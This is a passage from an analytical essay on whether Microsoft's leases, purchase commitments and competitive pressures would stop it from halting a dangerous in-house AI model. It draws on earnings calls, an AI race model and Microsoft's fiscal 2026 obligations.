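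On Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call, an analyst asked Nadella about talk that another hyperscaler had taken business that was rightfully Microsoft's. Nadella said that Microsoft had turned down some demand it could have served, because that demand was too concentrated in one customer, one place or one kind of computing. He said of each refusal that "the day after, I feel better". But on the same call he welcomed a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. He was being selective about customers while Microsoft expanded very quickly.

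Changing hardware was another reason for caution. In November 2025 Nadella gave a second interview, which Patel published as *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Asked why Microsoft had let some planned sites go, he said he didn't want to get stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation of chips. New generations need different power and cooling, so a building designed for current chips may be a poor fit for later ones. Spreading construction over several years lets Microsoft adapt each site to the chips it will hold.

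Nadella stressed that Microsoft still wanted the capacity, with some changes to where and when it would build and for what kinds of work. He also said Microsoft was starting many more projects and buying as much outside capacity as it could.

Nadella's best-known warning is probably his reference to 1873, made in July 2026 when he added to Hood's answer. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it could not sell enough bonds to finance the Northern Pacific Railway. This set off a financial panic, railway building collapsed and a long depression followed. Nadella did not tell this story on the call. He said that "all of us are reading this 1873 as the book to be read", then talked about having the right products, a good mix of customers and an efficient operation, which he compared to a railroad. He expected ups and downs but called the long-term shift to AI clear. He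 seems to have taken a lesson about surviving a crash from 1873, and he said nothing about building less.

The railway comparison only partly fits Microsoft. The railways of the 1870s depended on borrowed money, while Microsoft has paid for its data centers out of its own earnings. In October 2026 Hood still expected Microsoft to have positive free cash flow for fiscal 2027, according to Herrera, who also reported that Meta's had just turned negative. A crash would more likely hurt Microsoft through its customers and landlords, some of which rely on borrowing. But a railway that survived the panic still had usable track twenty years later, whereas Microsoft would still have its buildings but not the chips that take up most of its current spending, which would have gone out of use long before.

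Nadella was still refusing some business in October 2026. CRN quotes him as saying that selling a lot of capacity to "four customers" could produce a few quarters of growth but was "not a business". He said Microsoft would take large deals at the right price and otherwise wait while it built a broader set of customers. His position has been fairly consistent for almost two years, which makes it more credible than a single reassuring answer.

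### Meta's cancelled data centers

Hood said in July that hyperscalers have managed changes in demand for a long time. Meta is a recent example. In 2022 its revenue fell slightly, its share price collapsed and investors complained about its spending. Meta cancelled several data center projects and moved to a new, cheaper design that could handle both AI and ordinary computing. It wrote off about $1.3 billion of data center assets that year, just over 1% of its revenue. In February 2023 it cut its capex forecast for the year from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion, and it spent about $28 billion.

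So a hyperscaler can abandon projects already under way and easily survive the write-offs. Microsoft is larger and more profitable than Meta was then, but its commitments are also much larger than Meta's were.

But Meta was doing what its investors wanted, and its share price recovered strongly in 2023. It also changed the design partly to do more AI. Herrera reports that by October 2026, Meta expected to spend as much as $145 billion on capex in a single year. The cancellations made room for a much bigger expansion and were not a sign of restraint.

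### Turning away customers who want to buy

The main reply to Hood and Nadella is that they describe Microsoft's freedom to respond to weak demand, whereas the doctrine might require it to refuse strong demand because a system is unsafe.

Microsoft could stop ordering chips or leave a hall empty whether it had lost customers or decided to withhold a model, but its incentives would be very different. Buying fewer chips saves money and pleases investors when customers disappear, but it gives up revenue when they are waiting for the withheld model. Ordering late also helps less in that case, because a customer that is ready to pay will expect its capacity on the agreed date. Having a wide range of customers helps in a slump, but it would also mean that a wide range of companies would be asking when they could have the model.

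This reply is persuasive but slightly too strong, because Microsoft has turned down business when demand was strong. Other companies took the business that Nadella refused in 2025. In the November interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, projected that Oracle, then a fifth of Microsoft's size in this business, would be larger than Microsoft by the end of 2027, at gross margins of 35%. He suggested that Microsoft had created a rival by saying no. Nadella replied that it made no sense to be a host for one AI company on contracts with a limited life. He said he followed competitors' capacity figures but did not have to chase them, and that he was thinking about the next 50 years as well as the next five.

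Microsoft declined to let competitors set its pace here, even though the business was available. Someone who trusts the doctrine could reasonably argue that a safety halt would be a similar decision, since a system that escaped control would badly harm Microsoft's long-term interests.

These refusals are limited evidence that Microsoft could stop for safety reasons. First, Microsoft already had more demand than it could serve, so it could turn down its least attractive customers and sell the capacity to better ones. A safety halt would more likely affect its most attractive product. Second, the refusals avoided a risk to Microsoft's profits, and Nadella gave only commercial reasons for them. OpenAI got its computing elsewhere, so AI development as a whole did not obviously slow down.

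Nadella's remarks on research are more directly relevant to the doctrine. In the November interview, he said that research computing should count as research and development and grow on its own schedule, such as a tenfold increase over 16 months or two years. He described the rest of Microsoft's computing as "all demand driven". He would therefore protect the computing that Microsoft uses to develop new models from a fall in demand, and the ways of slowing down that Hood described might barely affect it.

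Hood had said something similar the month before. When an analyst asked how much revenue Azure was losing to the capacity shortage, she said Azure bore most of the impact because capacity went first to other uses, including Copilot, other Microsoft products and the company's research teams. She would not give a figure, but said Azure's revenue could have been higher.

So Microsoft was already giving up revenue to develop its own AI. This is evidence against the claim that its data centers force it to keep training. If Microsoft had mainly been responding to pressure to fill the data centers, it would have rented the research chips to Azure customers. This also fits the earlier example in which halting a training run freed chips for paying customers. But the same choice suggests that Microsoft's leaders highly value better models, and they might be reluctant to give one up even without pressure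 to pay for the buildings.

Withholding a finished model would be a harder test. Nadella said in July that customers should be able to swap any model for another, partly so that they can keep working if one becomes unavailable. CRN reports that, in the latest figures, 90% of Copilot queries used an automatic setting that chooses among models. If Microsoft held back one of its own models, it could often serve customers with another and keep most of the revenue, as long as the alternative was good enough and safe. If only the withheld model could do what customers wanted, they would have to wait until Microsoft could prove it safe, and Microsoft's freedom to hold it back would depend on how long they were willing to do so.

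## The view that rivals and customers set the pace, and capital only follows

How long customers would wait for a withheld model depends largely on what they could buy instead. On the third view, this matters more than anything in Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft builds data centers because customers want the best AI available and rivals are trying to supply it, so the race causes the spending. Even if Microsoft could cancel every lease tomorrow, it would still have the same rivals and the same reasons to keep up with them.

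If this view is right, shorter leases and chips that are easy to reassign wouldn't be enough to protect the doctrine. They would make it cheaper for Microsoft to stop, but they wouldn't prevent a rival from overtaking it. An agreement among the main companies might, and several of their leaders called for roughly that in September 2026.

### A race model with no money in it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which teams can move faster by skimping on safety. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

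Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, teams differ widely in capability and being less cautious rarely changes the winner, but when µ is small, a little less caution can decide the race.

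In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting corners until the gain and the cost are equal:

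*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(*en*)

If µ is at least as large as the enmity *e* times the number of teams *n*, every team chooses total safety and the risk is zero. With µ and *e* both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers the risk to 60%.

Knowing more about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. Take two teams with *e* at 1 and µ at 2. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, the formula gives zero risk. If each knows only its own, the risk is a third, and if both know both, it is about 42%. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions, while one with a long lead can keep them and still win. But when *e* and µ are both low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

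None of these quantities is money. The teams have no leases, depreciation or shareholders, and they cut corners anyway, so a dangerous race doesn't require capital commitments. This gives the third view only limited support, because the model leaves capital out and so can't show that it makes no difference. More chips would presumably make a real team more capable, but teams in the model get their capability by chance and can't buy more.

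The formula also gives a rough idea of how much Microsoft could reduce the risk by dropping out, which depends heavily on how many rivals it has. With µ and *e* at 1, one team's withdrawal from a race of five lowers the risk only from 80% to 75%. In a race of two, it removes the risk entirely because the remaining team has no competitor.

The model assumes a single winner, and in that respect it fits today's AI market poorly. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two or three years, with most businesses using several, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Coming second in such a market would be disappointing but not disastrous. Microsoft also has less to fear than most from a win by OpenAI, since it owns part of the company and rents it computing power. But the doctrine is mainly about superintelligence,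 where a single winner is more plausible than in the market for office assistants.

### What the heads of the companies have said

Two of Microsoft's main rivals have said that falling behind is a bigger risk than overspending. On 23 July 2024, Alphabet chief executive Sundar Pichai told analysts that investing too little was much riskier than investing too much, and that not being at the front had greater downsides (SiliconANGLE, 2024). In September 2025, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk (Fortune, 2025).

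These remarks rest on a comparison of two possible losses. Suppose a company would waste $200 billion by building for an AI boom that never came, and would lose $2 trillion in future business by missing one that did. Building is the better bet if the chance of a boom is above about 9%. The $2 trillion is invented, but with any large enough figure, a company that believes a rival would take the business has reason to spend heavily on AI even if it isn't confident about it.

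Jassy put more weight on customers. On Amazon's earnings call of 29 October 2026, he said customers were taking AI chips almost as fast as Amazon could install them, at a rate of one every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Wallstreetcn reports that Amazon's cloud business had $578 billion of undelivered orders, and that Jassy said Amazon had to invest to keep its lead. He treated demand and rivalry as two parts of the same reason to invest.

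All three men were defending their budgets, and fear of a competitor is an easy defence because nobody can check what would have happened if they had spent less. Still, none of them argued that past spending obliged him to continue. Nadella has been more willing than the other two to talk about building too much, and Microsoft's spending has grown more slowly than Alphabet's. Microsoft's capital spending in July to September 2026 was about 30% higher than a year earlier, while Alphabet's had more than doubled, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Microsoft's change in lease accounting probably explains only a small part of the gap.

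### Separating capital from competition

If data centers cause companies to race, companies without them should race less. OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest counterexamples, because both reached the frontier on rented computing. OpenAI trained GPT-4, which set the industry standard in 2023, on Microsoft's machines. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, reports that Anthropic's share prospectus shows how heavily it relies on Amazon and other cloud companies for computing.

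The labs now have large commitments of their own. Anthropic, for example, has promised to pay for computing whether or not it uses it. But the labs were already competing hard before they signed the largest of these contracts, so the contracts cannot have started the race. Capital still made the race possible, even if the motive came from elsewhere. Somebody had to pay for the machines, and OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4 if Microsoft or another company had not been willing to build them.

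Apple is a rich technology company that has mostly stayed out of the race. It spent $12.7 billion on capex in fiscal 2025, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's AI spending trails far behind other megacaps. It's not hurting sales* (2025). Its spending has been roughly flat since early 2023 and is below 5% of sales, according to a Chinese financial report, 智通财经's *AI资本开支狂潮下的“异类”* (2026). Microsoft, by comparison, spent about 35% of its revenue in cash on property and equipment in fiscal 2026.

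The table compares Apple with the four hyperscalers. Alphabet's figures come from Gerut, Meta's from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026), and Apple's free cash flow from MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026). The companies define capex differently, and Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, so only large differences are informative.

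| Company | Capex, calendar 2026 unless noted | Latest free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | −$42.4 billion (year to September 2026) |
| Alphabet | About $200 billion | −$9.1 billion (July to September 2026) |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | About $67 billion (year to June 2026) |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion (July to September 2026) |
| Apple | $12.7 billion (fiscal 2025) | $136.1 billion (fiscal 2026) |

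Apple's choice counts against a strong version of the third view, in which competition forces every large technology company to spend. But Apple sells phones and computers and does not run a cloud business. If Microsoft had made the same choice, Azure's customers could have taken their AI work to Amazon or Google. Apple also has neither large AI data centers nor a leading frontier model, so we cannot tell from its case which would have led to the other.

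The four hyperscalers spend on a similar scale although they take different public positions on safety. Suleyman's doctrine puts containment first. Zuckerberg told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worried more about centralization than about other AI risks, and in an essay that August he opposed any policy that slowed American model releases "even by a month". Google and Amazon have published frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each capability would require. If these positions determined how much the companies built, Microsoft's and Meta's spending should differ more than it does.

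This suggests that the companies' spending has a shared cause, and rivalry and customer demand are both good candidates. It is weaker evidence about whether a company would halt a dangerous model. Microsoft could build as much as Meta and still act differently when a model failed a test, because Suleyman's pledge does not limit how many data centers Microsoft may own.

### Whether investors want less spending

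Russell predicted that investors would remove a chief executive who stopped racing. This assumes that investors want the race to continue, but their behaviour in late 2026 was mixed.

On 22 October, Meta's shares fell 7% after it reported negative free cash flow and raised the lower end of its capex forecast, even though its revenue and adjusted earnings beat forecasts. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, interprets the fall as a sign of growing concern about the cost of data centers. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on 28 October, and Amazon's fell 5% to 7% the next day. Shares in Microsoft, which spent less than analysts expected and predicted that its free cash flow would stay positive, rose about 2.5%.

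Investors may not have been rewarding restraint, because each company also reported other news. Growth in Google's search business had slowed sharply, Amazon's holiday forecast was disappointing, and Azure had grown faster than expected. Meta is the clearest case because its other results were good, but even there investors may have objected more to how it would pay for its data centers than to the data centers themselves. Alphabet had already sold shares to fund its building, and Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that the company's capex was 121% of its operating cash flow.

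The sell-off on 5 November had a different cause. Two days earlier, Democrats had won both houses of Congress and voters had backed limits on data centers. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that investors feared an early end to the building boom. The S&P 500 closed 4.4% lower (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Shares in the companies that supply the boom fell most. Nvidia lost 9% during the day and AMD, another chipmaker, lost 15%, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

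On news that Microsoft might have to build less, its shares were down 2.8% at midday, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was down 5.2%. This fits the idea that Microsoft's shareholders could tolerate a slower build-out, at least if the same limits applied to its rivals. It doesn't show that they would accept a halt by Microsoft alone.

Shares fell again on 4 December, and the Nasdaq lost 2.4%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had barely changed in two months, at about $50 billion, after a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. Oracle, which had expanded quickly by taking the kind of AI business Nadella turned down, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. Part of the day's decline was unrelated to demand, because Nvidia was also expected to miss a deadline for filing its accounts.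 But OpenAI's figures are a small piece of evidence that a newer model doesn't reliably bring in more money.

Investors are therefore putting some pressure on companies to spend less, particularly those that have run out of spare cash. The companies had not yielded to this pressure by the end of October. Meta said it would "continue investing aggressively", Alphabet confirmed its plans for the year, and Amazon expected to spend significantly more in 2027. Dan Ives, an analyst whom Oreskovic quotes, responded to the November sell-off by predicting that capex growth would peak in 2027, a year or two earlier than he had thought, but he still expected the industry to spend more than $1 trillion that year.

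When companies keep building against their shareholders' wishes, shareholder pressure is probably not the reason they build. This supports the third view over the claim that capital markets compel the race. The evidence is limited, however. The companies have not reported results since the sell-off, and a 7% fall is mild compared with the collapse that led Meta to cancel data centers in 2022. Zuckerberg is also unusually free to ignore investors because he controls Meta through shares with extra votes. Nobody has that kind of control over Microsoft, so a long slump could restrain its spending more easily.

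### How each company's commitments affect the others

The main reply to the third view is that competition leads companies to build, but what they build also changes the competition. Public companies have to disclose large commitments, so their rivals can see them. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some stretching past 2031. Microsoft's capacity planners can read that figure and assume that Google will have a great deal of computing power by 2030.

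In Dixit's model, a newcomer stays out of the market because it sees the incumbent's capacity. The hyperscalers are already in the market and can afford to respond, so when one company commits to building, the others may build more instead. The race model gives a similar result, because its teams usually take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are.

If each company spends more when it expects its rivals to, a cut by Microsoft would lower its rivals' spending too. Suppose two companies would each spend $100 billion a year for their own reasons, and each adds 50 cents for every dollar it expects the other to spend. They end up spending $200 billion each. If one then cuts its own plans by $20 billion, its spending eventually falls to about $173 billion and its rival's to about $187 billion. The total falls by $40 billion, twice the original cut. Spending that began as a result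 of the race would then also be driving it, so cutting it would slow both companies.

Nobody has measured how strongly the hyperscalers respond to one another, and the 50 cents is only an illustration. Nadella's refusal to chase competitors' capacity figures suggests a weak response, while Pichai's and Zuckerberg's remarks suggest a stronger one. A cut by Microsoft could even lead rivals to build more. When Microsoft turned away AI business in 2025, other companies built the capacity to serve it. As long as demand for computing power exceeds supply, rivals are likely to take over much of what Microsoft gives up.

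## How much of the commitment Microsoft could cancel, defer or resell

Microsoft's contracts limit how much capacity it can leave to its rivals. Its annual report for fiscal 2026 lists $743.8 billion in contractual obligations as of June 30, 2026, about four times the $182.9 billion in cash its operations brought in that year. The amounts below are rounded, and fiscal 2027 runs from July 2026 to June 2027.

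| Obligation | Due in fiscal 2027 | Due later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases | $32.4 billion | $411.1 billion | $443.5 billion |
| Purchase commitments | $169.0 billion | $25.1 billion | $194.1 billion |
| Construction commitments | $29.8 billion | $4.7 billion | $34.6 billion |
| Debt repayments | $9.3 billion | $36.9 billion | $46.1 billion |
| Interest on debt | $1.4 billion | $24.1 billion | $25.6 billion |
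| Total | $241.9 billion | $501.9 billion | $743.8 billion |

Microsoft has issued no new debt since fiscal 2024, so the two debt rows have little to do with the current build-out. The other three rows total $672.1 billion. Most of that is for data centers, but Microsoft does not disclose how much is for AI rather than ordinary cloud services.

Construction commitments are contracts with builders, and nearly all the money is due within a year. Microsoft could tell the builders to stop, but they would normally expect payment for finished work and materials already on order, so Microsoft would save less the later it stopped a project.

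The purchase commitments include open purchase orders, which suppliers have not yet filled, and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige Microsoft to pay for an agreed amount even if it doesn't use it all. If other buyers are waiting, a supplier may let Microsoft cancel or delay an open order cheaply, but cancelling a take-or-pay contract saves nothing. Microsoft reports the two together and does not disclose the cancellation terms of either.

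A supplier that lost one of Microsoft's orders could probably sell the same chips to someone else, because other buyers are currently waiting. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley count of $1.7 trillion in purchase commitments at seven companies, including Microsoft, its main cloud rivals and the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. But Microsoft could struggle to recover any money it has paid in advance. Its cash spending on "other investing" rose by $22.2 billion in fiscal 2026, mainly to help it buy components, and suppliers may hold part of that as advance payment.

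### Leases that have not started

The lease row already includes leases that have not yet commenced, so adding their $329.1 billion to the $743.8 billion would count it twice. Microsoft owed $114.4 billion on leases that were already running ($24.7 billion on operating leases and $89.7 billion on finance leases) and $329.1 billion on leases that had not started, for a total of $443.5 billion.

A lease commences when the landlord makes the property available, not when the tenant signs. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) explains that for a data center, this usually means the building is finished and has power. If Microsoft signs a lease in 2026 for a hall that opens in 2029, the lease stays off its balance sheet and Microsoft pays no rent until 2029.

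These leases have grown faster than anything else Microsoft owes. Microsoft reported $92.7 billion of them in June 2025. The total had reached $196.6 billion by March 2026 and rose by another $132.5 billion in the next three months, according to 钟 (2026), in *微软第四财季新增数据中心租约超1300亿美元，AI算力扩张加速*. The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026) treats that rise as the value of the leases Microsoft signed in the quarter. btw.media points out that the two can differ, because leases leave the total when they start, and others change or fall through. If any large leases started that quarter, Microsoft must have signed more than $130 billion of new ones.

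The June total is probably out of date. Microsoft then expected the leases to start by fiscal 2033, but its September filing moved the last start date to fiscal 2034, according to Sean. Sean also puts the combined total for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle at about $1.3 trillion, up from $1.09 trillion in Reuters' August article *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026).

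In the Reuters article, Murugaboopathy warns that if demand fails, the companies could be left with capacity that is "difficult to shed". Whether this is true of Microsoft depends on terms that it mostly keeps private. In its 2026 report, Microsoft states that some of the arrangements depend on "certain contractual conditions being met", a qualification that was missing a year earlier. It does not say what the conditions are or how much of the $329.1 billion they cover.

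Microsoft may not be able to cancel a conditional lease whenever it likes. The conditions would typically require the landlord to obtain permits, finance or a power connection by a certain date. Microsoft could cancel if the landlord failed to do so, but otherwise it would have to take the building even if it no longer wanted it.

Microsoft may also be able to renegotiate or leave contracts with suppliers that deliver late, if those contracts have penalties for delay. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) relays reports by Bloomberg and CNBC that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies after some outside suppliers delivered capacity late. But Microsoft could not count on a supplier being late when a safety problem arose.

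Alphabet describes its pending leases as having "noncancelable" terms of one to 25 years, as quoted by Fortune (2026). Microsoft gives terms of one to 20 years without calling them noncancelable. That omission is not strong evidence that Microsoft can cancel, because under US accounting rules the term of a lease is the period in which the tenant cannot leave, plus any later years in which it could leave but is reasonably certain not to. Most of Microsoft's total is probably binding, though it may include some years in which Microsoft could leave. Some of its existing leases also have options to terminate within a year.

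Even a short lease can be expensive to leave. GlobeSt (2026), a property news site, reports that the credit rating agency Moody's found hyperscalers increasingly signing data center leases of about five years instead of the usual 10 to 15. In return, landlords typically want a residual value guarantee, a promise to compensate them if the tenant leaves and the building has lost value. If Microsoft guaranteed that a building would be worth $300 million when it left after five years, and the building was then worth only $200 million, Microsoft would owe the landlord $100 million. Microsoft does not say how many of its leases work this way. Its finance leases have an average of 13 years left and its operating leases six, so five-year leases are probably not yet typical for Microsoft.

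If Microsoft could not cancel a lease, it could try to sublet the building. Its four largest competitors for data center space are still signing leases, so one of them might well take over a finished site with power. As with chips, subletting would work much better if Microsoft were the only company trying to get out of its commitments.

### When the payments fall due

The $241.9 billion due in fiscal 2027 is $59 billion more than Microsoft's cash from operations in fiscal 2026. This comparison assumes that cash from operations stays flat and that Microsoft pays everything on schedule. It also counts interest and operating lease rent twice, because the $241.9 billion includes them and cash from operations is calculated after subtracting them.

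Microsoft's cash from operations grew by 34% in fiscal 2026, and growth of 32% in fiscal 2027 would cover the whole amount. Even with no growth, Microsoft could pay by using most of its $76.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and suspending dividends and share repurchases, which cost more than $43 billion in fiscal 2026. Its commitments are very large, but they do not make it dependent on lenders.

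Microsoft's commitments for fiscal 2027 weaken Hood's claim that the company can simply slow its chip purchases. Purchase and construction commitments due that year came to $198.9 billion, compared with the $115.9 billion in cash that Microsoft paid for property and equipment in fiscal 2026. The comparison is inexact because purchase commitments can include things other than equipment. But if Microsoft had stopped placing orders on July 1, 2026, it would probably still have spent more in fiscal 2027 than in fiscal 2026, unless suppliers let it cancel or delay.

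Only $29.8 billion of these commitments falls due after June 2027. Microsoft can therefore cut little of its spending within a year but much more after that. Each new order extends the committed period, so the chance to make large cuts stays about a year away unless Microsoft stops ordering.

The leases, by contrast, require small payments each year for a long time. A 20-year lease that started in fiscal 2033 would run into the 2050s. If the $329.1 billion of pending leases lasted 15 years on average and all ran at once, they would cost about $22 billion a year. Existing leases will cost about $9 billion in fiscal 2030, so the total would be about $31 billion, or 17% of fiscal 2026 cash from operations. If the pending leases averaged 10 years, the total would be about $42 billion, or 23%.

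The shorter average may be more accurate. Microsoft owes $13.2 billion in fiscal 2027 on leases that had started by June 2026. The other $19.2 billion of that year's lease payments is for leases that had not yet started, a surprisingly high amount for agreements that will start at various times over seven years. Some of them are probably short, or require large payments early. Short leases would cost Microsoft more each year but would release it sooner.

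Payments so far in the future are also worth less today. Microsoft discounts its finance leases at an average of 4.5% a year. If it paid the $329.1 billion in 15 equal annual payments starting four years from now, the present value at that rate would be about $206 billion. The commitment is therefore a smaller burden than a $329.1 billion debt due immediately.

### Why expected capex fell by $15 billion

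Microsoft's capex forecast is a poor guide to how much of its commitment it could cancel, defer or resell, because the company now assumes its buildings will last longer, which lowered the forecast without reducing its plans. The forecast for calendar 2026 fell from roughly $190 billion in April to about $175 billion in July, according to btw.media.

Accountants often treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of the asset's remaining life. When Microsoft assumed that a new data center would last 15 years, any lease of more than about 11 years passed that test. Now that it assumes 25 years, a lease has to last almost 19 years to pass, so new leases of 11 to 19 years tend not to count as capex. Some will still count as finance leases under other tests, such as whether the rent adds up to nearly the full value of the building.

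A 15-year lease on a new building at $100 million a year would add about $1.07 billion to Microsoft's capex on the day it started if it were a finance lease, and nothing if it were an operating lease. The $1.07 billion is the present value of the rent at 4.5%. Either way, Microsoft would pay $1.5 billion over 15 years for the same building. The total in the obligations table would also be the same, because Microsoft puts both kinds of lease in one row.

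The new assumption took effect on July 1, so it moved about $15 billion out of capex in six months. In all of fiscal 2026, Microsoft took on $24.6 billion of finance leases. The effect was visible by October, when Microsoft cited a lower share of finance leases as one reason its cash spending on property and equipment was growing faster than its capex, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社 (2026), in *微软，业绩全面超预期*.

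The $175 billion forecast covers calendar 2026, which includes only the first half of fiscal 2027. Some reports wrongly apply it to all of fiscal 2027, for which Microsoft said in July only that capex would grow. Readers who compare the misdated figure with the earlier $190 billion could wrongly conclude that Microsoft was planning to slow down.

The longer assumed life would increase the loss Microsoft reported if it abandoned a building. After ten years, a building that cost $1 billion would have a remaining value of $333 million in Microsoft's accounts under the old assumption and $600 million under the new one. If Microsoft then closed the building and could not sell it, it would report that remaining value as a loss. The cash would already be spent in either case, but executives who worry about how a loss looks would have more reason to keep the building open.

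### What three kinds of stop would cost

People who say that Microsoft cannot afford to stop may have very different decisions in mind, such as halting one of its own models, halting data center construction, or refusing to host frontier models from any company. The estimates below are rough, and the following paragraphs set out their assumptions.

| Decision | Rough cost | Does the pledge require it? |
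|---|---|---|
| Halt one in-house model and resell its computing capacity | $3 billion to $20 billion, once | Yes, if the model might escape control |
| Abandon all unfinished data centers | $90 billion to $270 billion over two decades or more, plus lost growth | No |
| Refuse to host any frontier model | $21 billion to $37 billion a year at early 2026 levels, and rising | No |

For the in-house model, suppose Microsoft plans a six-month training run that uses $1 billion of computing, the low end of the *International AI Safety Report*'s projection for the next generation. It halts the run halfway, after using $500 million. Moving the chips to paying customers takes two months, which costs another $333 million. In April, Microsoft said its AI business was bringing in more than $37 billion a year. If the model would have raised that revenue by 5% for one year, Microsoft also loses $1.85 billion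 in revenue. The total is about $2.7 billion, or 1.5% of the cash from its operations in fiscal 2026.

While demand exceeds supply, two months is probably a cautious allowance for how long the chips would stand idle. Hood said in July that when engineers freed up capacity by making the fleet more efficient, Microsoft sold it within the same quarter. If lack of demand left the chips idle for a full year, the total would rise to about $4.4 billion. If the run cost $10 billion, the top of the projected range, the total would be about $10 billion even with a quick resale.

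The revenue estimate is the weakest part of this calculation. If the halted model would have raised AI revenue by half, the loss would be $18.5 billion and the total about $19 billion. That would hurt, but it is only about a tenth of a year's cash from operations. The estimate also leaves out customers who might take all their business to a rival, which could become the largest cost if the model were exceptional.

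Microsoft might also find that the problem lay in a method common to all its most advanced models, and have to stop work on them all. It spent $35.6 billion on research and development in fiscal 2026, including Windows, Office and Xbox, so its own AI research must have cost less than that. Stopping the AI research would save most of what it costs. Microsoft would then depend on other companies for its best models, as it largely did until 2025.

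In the milder form of a construction halt, Microsoft would finish everything it had contracted for and sign nothing new. It would owe no penalties, and for a while hardly anyone outside the company would notice, because leases it has already signed would keep providing new buildings until fiscal 2034. Such a halt would do very little to slow AI development in the next year or two.

In the drastic form, Microsoft would also abandon every unfinished site. In June 2026 it had $34.6 billion of construction commitments and $329.1 billion of pending leases, a total of $363.7 billion. If it could cancel, sublet or sell a quarter of this, it would still owe about $273 billion for buildings it did not use. Shedding half would leave about $182 billion, and shedding three quarters would leave about $91 billion. Nobody outside Microsoft and its landlords can tell which of these is most realistic, because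 Microsoft does not disclose the cancellation terms.

Many of the chips due for delivery to Microsoft in fiscal 2027 are presumably meant for buildings that would no longer open. Microsoft could resell them while chips were scarce, but it would be selling a large number at once.

The lost growth could cost Microsoft more than the empty buildings. Microsoft plans to expand from about 12 gigawatts of data center capacity to more than 38 by 2032, according to 网易科技's *微软新增逾1300亿美元数据中心租约，计划将算力扩大逾两倍* (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nadella said Microsoft added one gigawatt in April to June 2026, so the plan, at a little over four gigawatts a year, would roughly continue the current pace. Azure was earning about $133 billion a year by September, or $11 billion per gigawatt. If new capacity earned the same, the additional 26 gigawatts would bring in almost $290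 billion a year by 2032. That estimate is very uncertain because prices could fall a long way by then, but the potential revenue is why Microsoft would resist a halt to construction much more strongly than the loss of one model.

Refusing to host frontier models would cost Microsoft revenue immediately. Frontier model companies provided just over a tenth of its $214 billion in cloud revenue for fiscal 2026, or at least $21 billion. The loss would be larger, because other customers also pay to use frontier models through Azure and Copilot. A reasonable upper limit on the annual loss, as of early 2026, is the whole AI business's annual revenue rate of $37 billion, which equals about 11% of Microsoft's fiscal 2026 revenue. That business had grown by 123% in a year, and at the same pace it would pass $80 billion a year by early 2027.

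Microsoft would keep some of this revenue, because it could still sell smaller and older models. But it would have to keep paying for the chips and buildings it had acquired for the larger ones. It would also break promises to customers, since an unknown part of its $677 billion in contracted revenue depends on frontier models.

Suleyman's pledge requires only the first of these three decisions. If one of Microsoft's models might escape control, the company could keep the pledge by ending the training run, withholding the model from customers and using the chips for something safer. It would not have to cancel a lease or turn away OpenAI. Halting a model would leave Microsoft's $743.8 billion in obligations almost unchanged, so those obligations are weak evidence that it cannot keep the pledge.

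Microsoft can afford the pledge partly because it covers only Microsoft's own models. To stop a customer from training a similarly dangerous model in the same data center, Microsoft would have to turn the customer away, which would bring it much closer to the third decision and its costs.

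## What the 2025 lease pullbacks showed, and the expansion that followed

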